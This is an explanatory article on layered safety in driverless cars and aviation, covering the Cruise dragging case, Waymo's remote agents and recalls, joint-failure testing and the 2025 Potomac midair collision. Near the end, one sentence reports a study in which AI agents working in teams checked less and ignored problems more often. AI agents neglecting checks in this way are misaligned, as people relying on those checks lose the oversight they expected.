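On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 miles an hour (30 kilometres an hour), according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver would probably have hit her too, but would have been much less likely to drive on. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had lost track of where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and made an error about the car's own position. The software recorded a side collision, so the car pulled over. This fallback is sensible after a side collision and was meant to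 make the car safe, but here it caused more harm.

Cruise had remote staff, but the car did not wait for their approval. At its top speed, the car would have covered 6 metres in less than two seconds. Even allowing for acceleration and braking, the staff would have had only a few seconds to open a video feed and understand it. The Autopian quotes one account from the remote staff that "you could see and hear the bumps" and another that the car was already pulling over. An internal investigation never established exactly what they saw, Fortune (2024) reported. Even if remote staff understand the situation immediately, they can prevent this kind of harm only if the car stays still until they have looked.

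California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise then commissioned outside reviews of the collision and of its dealings with regulators.

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child at a lower speed in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there while a remote agent called the emergency services. The agent later directed it to the kerb. However, Waymo told a US senator the following month that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from a person. It did not explain how a car would first check that nobody is underneath it.

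### What remote helpers can do

When a driverless car's software can't interpret a scene, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question to an operations centre. A helper looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for details. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by leaving the motorway and stopping.

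Most of the companies said their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Tesla lets its staff do so as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had used it only in training.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Those cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so the agents could spend less than two minutes on the average ride. They therefore could not supervise every ride continuously, but these figures do not measure how often the cars need help. Waymo said its software resolves most requests before an agent answers. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, none of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene.

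Markey's office also criticised Waymo for employing half its agents in the Philippines, where the median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 in the United States. This would be serious for remote driving, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres during the 500-millisecond round trip, before counting the agent's reaction time. The delay matters much less when a stopped car is waiting for advice that takes several seconds to give.

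A remote agent's bad advice can cause trouble even when it arrives without delay. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children, and its software prompted a remote agent to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB reported that the agent answered "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, so the mistake is not evidence against the overseas staff.

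The incident weakens the companies' claim that their software will reject dangerous advice. The software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting advice that it requests because its own assessment is uncertain.

### What regulators require

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that let the driver look away on motorways. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, except in an emergency. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, and handle emergencies without waiting for the driver to take over. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that the driver has to supervise, and requires them to monitor the driver's attention and give increasingly strong warnings. The United States has not adopted either regulation.

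American companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but no federal standard covers remote helpers' qualifications, workload or connection delays. California sets training requirements for remote helpers, which the robotaxi company Zoox says it follows. Germany goes further, requiring driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres and switch off the driving system remotely.

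After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended stronger federal standards for partial automation, better driver monitoring and mandatory recording of crash data, but it has no power to require them. Markey's office has announced a bill that addresses where remote helpers are located, their qualifications and delays in their connection to the cars. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

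### What cars could borrow from the cockpit

The pilot monitoring has training, a script to follow and often minutes to act, while a driver supervising a self-driving car has a few seconds and usually no colleague. More training would not give the driver more time, but some cockpit practices could still help.

Some evidence supports **attention monitoring**, especially when someone acts on the results. Hickman and Hanowski (2011) studied two trucking companies that installed cameras triggered by events such as hard braking. Once managers began reviewing the videos with drivers, the rate of unsafe events fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

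After the crash, Uber installed a similar system, which sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. If it had been in the car that night, it could have detected the driver's 26.5-second glance away from the road more than 20 minutes before the impact.

Warnings alone are less reliable. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported on 14 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month. After the first week, they let far fewer warnings escalate, but they also learned to do other things between warnings. Drivers can therefore learn to respond to an attention monitor's warnings without watching the road more carefully.

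Scheduled checks suit paid staff better than private drivers. In a test car, a front-seat passenger could call out each pedestrian near the road, and the safety driver could answer. If two calls went unanswered, the passenger could press a stop button, much as the pilot monitoring can take control of an aircraft. Nobody appears to have measured how well this would work in test cars. The cockpit evidence is mixed, since airline crews missed about a third of their "1,000 feet to go" calls.

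The driverless-shuttle company May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Neither company has published error rates that would show whether the difference matters.

Better questions may be the most useful thing that remote supervision can borrow from aviation. A helper can answer "No" to a question about a school bus without looking carefully, just as a pilot can answer "checked" to a checklist item. The software could instead ask the helper to report the position of the stop arm and the colour of the lights. For a decision that could endanger children, a second helper could answer without seeing the first answer. A stopped car can usually wait a few more seconds for this, and it can stay where it is if the answers differ. Both helpers would still depend on the car's cameras, so a blocked view could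 mislead them.

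## Testing the layers together and watching them in service

To find out how often a car's layers fail together, testers have to put several of them through the same hazards and count the joint failures.

### Counting joint failures

Suppose testers stage 10,000 hazards in simulation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. In each one, they record whether the planner proposes a dangerous path. If it does, they check whether the guard blocks that path. Otherwise, they give the guard a dangerous path they wrote for the same scene and check whether it blocks that one.

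| | Guard blocks a dangerous path | Guard misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's path is safe | 9,360 | 440 | 9,800 |
| Planner's path is dangerous | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The guard misses 5% of all the hazards. If the two layers failed independently, the guard would also miss about 5% of the planner's 200 failures, or 10. It actually misses 60, or 30%. The car needs the guard only in those 200 cases, so the safety calculation should use 30%. A developer who used 5% would expect a sixth of the true number of crashes.

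The precision of this figure depends on the number of planner failures, not the number of hazards. With 200 planner failures, the guard's true miss rate probably lies between 24% and 37%. If the planner had failed only 20 times and the guard had missed 6 of those cases, the range would be 12% to 54%. Joint failures therefore become harder to measure as the planner improves, so testers have to search for hazards that still make it fail.

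Testers can learn more by sorting the 60 cases. If the guard missed 50 of the planner's 100 failures at night but only 10 of the 100 by day, darkness would be a common cause. The 30% miss rate would also apply only to the staged mix of day and night. If a fifth of the planner's failures on real roads happen at night, the guard would miss about 18% of all its failures there. Engineers who then improve the guard's night vision need fresh hazards for the next test, because they could tune the guard to pass the original 60 without making it better at anything else.

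### Breaking things on purpose

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately introduce a fault and watch how the other layers respond. They might freeze a camera image, delay a message by half a second or shift the car's estimated position sideways.

One useful test is to delete a pedestrian from the planner's world model but leave her in the raw sensor data. A guard with its own perception should still block a path that would hit her. If it approves the path, the guard and the planner share information somewhere, even if the designers believed they were independent.

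The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. The A330 filter that failed on Qantas flight 72 would have passed any test that used only single false spikes. To expose the weakness, testers would have had to inject two spikes and vary the gap until the second arrived just as the 1.2-second hold ended. Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, so fault injection complements the staged hazards rather than replacing them.

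Testers also have to run each layer with the others disabled, in simulation or on a closed track. With both layers on, they would see only the 60 joint failures. If a new software version doubled the planner's failures to 400 while an improved guard missed 15% of them, there would still be 60 joint failures. An emergency backup can hide a failing guard in the same way.

Tests with everything switched on are still necessary, because layers can interfere with each other, as Uber feared its radar and Volvo's would.

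### How aviation watches its layers

No test covers everything that happens in years of service, so airlines and regulators keep collecting evidence after certification:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | Mistakes and close calls, with the crew's explanation | Events that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting |
| Flight data review | Unusual speeds, heights and alerts on ordinary flights | Why the crew acted as they did |
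| Cockpit observation | Skipped checks that leave no other trace | Rare events, and how crews behave when nobody is watching |

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes several American programmes in which pilots and controllers can voluntarily report their own mistakes. Their names are removed and they are not punished. NASA runs another programme, open to everyone in aviation, and publishes the reports. When any of this evidence reveals a dangerous defect in an aircraft type, the regulator can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which makes a fix mandatory. EASA issued one for the A320's computers in November 2025.

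Reports and recorded data can differ widely. Near Washington's Reagan National Airport, pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters. Between 2021 and 2024, data from airliners in the same area showed 5,328 traffic advisories caused by helicopters, more than 1,300 a year. Most of those encounters were probably harmless, but a safety manager who read only the reports would have had little idea how common they were.

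To spot a trend in such data, organisations use *safety performance indicators*. An indicator is a measured rate with a limit attached, chosen to show whether an assumption behind the safety case still holds. For example, a car's safety case might assume that the guard misses no more than 5% of the planner's dangerous paths. Each time the emergency backup has to brake for a real danger, the guard has missed one. If the guard blocks 950 dangerous paths in a month and the backup catches another 50, the indicator stands at 5%. If the next month's figures are 880 and 120, it stands at 12%, and the company should investigate even if nobody has been hurt. (The indicator leaves out dangers that both layers missed, so the company also has to count crashes and near misses.)

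### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National, killing all 67 people aboard both. The NTSB found weaknesses in every layer that should have kept the two aircraft apart.

The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, where the maximum altitude was 200 feet. The jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal approach to that runway, and even closer if it flew nearer the middle of the river. The FAA had not designed the route to keep the two apart, but most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed thought that staying below the published altitude would do so. FAA rules required an annual review of the route chart, but the agency could not produce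 records of any such reviews.

When a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and accepts responsibility for avoiding it, no minimum distance applies. Controllers relied on this procedure, called visual separation, to keep traffic moving. Without it, they would have had to keep the aircraft 1.5 miles apart or 500 feet apart vertically.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away. It was one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark. The instructor pilot almost immediately said he had it in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong lights. Poor radio reception had cut the word "circling" from the controller's message, and only 5–7% of arrivals from the south used runway 33, so the crew had little reason to look to their left. The controller later told them to pass behind the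 jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, although enough staff were on duty to split the work. He had 12 aircraft on his frequencies. A conflict alert sounded, but researchers have estimated that 81–87% of such alerts are nuisances. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, but did not warn either crew that they were about to collide.

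Small errors, each within its permitted tolerance, can add up to more than 100 feet on a Black Hawk's altimeter. The crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet too low, so at the collision height of 278 feet they would have believed they were under the 200-foot limit. The error was larger than the 75-foot gap that the route provided.

The jet's TCAS warned of traffic about 20 seconds before impact, but the pilots were trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. TCAS then gave no command to climb or descend, because it does not issue those commands below 900 feet during a descent. The jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. In simulations of the accident, the newer ACAS Xa, with commands allowed down to 300 feet, cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The simulations covered only this encounter, so they did not measure how many false commands the lower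 limit would cause on ordinary approaches.

The layers were not independent. Darkness made it harder for each crew to see the other aircraft, and heavy traffic overloaded the controller and encouraged him to rely on the pilots to see each other. People also trusted layers that were weaker than they thought. The Army's pilots relied on the route for separation, while the controller relied on the helicopter crew to see the jet.

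#### The warnings in the data

The FAA already had the evidence. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Many of these encounters were legal because the pilots were using visual separation, but in 85 of them the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. On the northern part of Route 4, where the collision happened, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights that analysts examined flew above the altitude limit at some point.

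Controllers had also given specific warnings. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group at the tower proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4, without success. The group then asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

A badly chosen indicator could even have been reassuring. The airport had 13.9 TCAS resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But TCAS does not issue these advisories at the height where the collision happened, so the rate could not reveal the danger there. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories. The height limit on resolution advisories therefore removed both the last layer of protection and the requirement to report conflicts at low height.

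Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered an alert on an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The Army had no programme for reviewing its helicopters' flight data, and its safety database held no near-miss reports from the area.

#### The dispute over the fixes

The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 in March 2025. This went further than the NTSB's urgent recommendation, which was to close the section when runway 33 was in use. In September 2026, however, the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 later recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* explains that this rating can mean disagreement, an inadequate alternative or a failure to act within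 a reasonable time.

The main dispute is over *ADS-B In*, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots aloud. In the NTSB's simulations, it would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA has not said whether it will require the equipment. It told the NTSB that it had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six more and had issued a directive on keeping helicopters and aeroplanes apart. These measures are useful, but they strengthen earlier layers and don't give pilots a better warning if those layers fail. However, ADS-B In works best when every aircraft broadcasts its position, and wrong settings had stopped the Black Hawk from doing so. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the NTSB was also pressing Congress to reconcile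 competing House and Senate bills.

A committee that Congress requested found that some hazards remained. It criticised the FAA for correcting breaches of procedure without examining the conditions that led to them, according to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*. During four days of operations in November 2026, the airport's controllers assigned no altitudes to helicopters, the committee said in a briefing covered by AIN's *Task Group* (2026). After the accident, the FAA had put the word "should" before the altitudes on the helicopter chart. In FAA terminology, that word makes the altitudes optional, but the Army's agreement with the agency still treated them as mandatory.

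### One fault in thousands of cars

Driverless-car companies send crash reports to NHTSA only after harm has occurred. The reports don't include how far each company's cars drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. A company can count its own near misses because its cars record every trip, but the public and competitors normally learn of one only if the company publishes it or a bystander films it.

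Waymo's experience with school buses shows why companies should keep measuring after a fix. In December 2025 the company recalled its driving software because its cars had passed school buses stopped for children. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update. By then the Austin school district had reported 19 cases, including five after an earlier update meant to solve the problem. The violations continued after the recall, and the remote agent's mistaken answer about a school bus came a month later.

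Construction zones caused a similar sequence. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, gives the dates:

- **11 and 19 April 2026:** In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' awareness of closures.
- **18 May:** Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.
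- **19 May:** Waymo restricts freeway driving again.
- **8 June:** Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 cars.
- **16 to 29 June:** Waymo updates the whole fleet. The cars begin returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo's Bay Area freeway service took longer to return. At the end of July it had not yet resumed but was expected back within days (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that the recall was Waymo's sixth, after one in May over cars that drove into flooded roads.

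Waymo said the cars in the May incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If the second explanation is right, a safety function steered the cars into a different danger. A guard that checked only for collisions might have approved the path, because there was space between the cones.

The recall report puts the share of affected cars with the defect at 100%. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary. If each of the 3,871 cars drives 12 hours a day, a situation that one car meets every 100,000 hours will occur somewhere in the fleet about every two days. Someone who drives for an hour a day would meet it about once in 270 years.

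Shared software also has advantages. Waymo could take every car off the freeways at once and repair them all within two weeks, which nobody could do with 3,871 human drivers. But a faulty update can spread just as quickly. A company can limit the harm by releasing an update to 40 cars first, but those cars would need about seven months to drive 100,000 hours, so a small trial can catch common faults but not rare ones.

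A fault that appears across a whole fleet at once can also overwhelm the next layer. If one fault stopped 300 Waymo cars at the same time, the 70 or so remote agents on duty would have to deal with them all. Companies should include this case in their tests.

### The case against adding layers

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to intervene. Safety devices add parts and therefore interactions. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

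Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), argued that backups can hide faults and change how people behave. Someone who knows a colleague will check the work may check it less carefully, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Nancy Leveson argues that many accidents happen when every component works as specified but the combination is unsafe, a problem that extra copies of a component do not solve.

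A second check can make matters worse even if it catches many errors. Suppose one inspector misses 10% of faults, and the company adds a second who catches half of the faults the first one misses. If the first inspector then relaxes and misses 25%, the pair misses 12.5%, more than the first inspector used to miss alone.

Skitka's experiments give this argument some support, since pairs of students caught no more errors than individuals. Similarly, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents working in teams checked less and ignored problems more often than a single agent, largely because responsibility was spread among them.

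Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow. They found organisations that ran dangerous, complex operations for years with very few serious accidents, and credited overlapping checks, constant training and a willingness to report mistakes. Sagan replied that a good record can hide a series of near misses. This happened at Reagan National until 2025.

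Removing layers has risks too. When Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking, it simplified the car, which Perrow's argument would support, but it also removed a layer that might have saved Elaine Herzberg.

The objection applies most strongly to adding another person or alarm that does the same job as the existing ones. It is much weaker against a simple guard that works differently and goes unnoticed until the last moment, like the F-16's automatic pull-up, because people have little opportunity to rely on it in ordinary flying. Developers can also test the objection by measuring how often the first layer fails before and after they add the second. They can then remove the second layer if it catches fewer failures than it causes.
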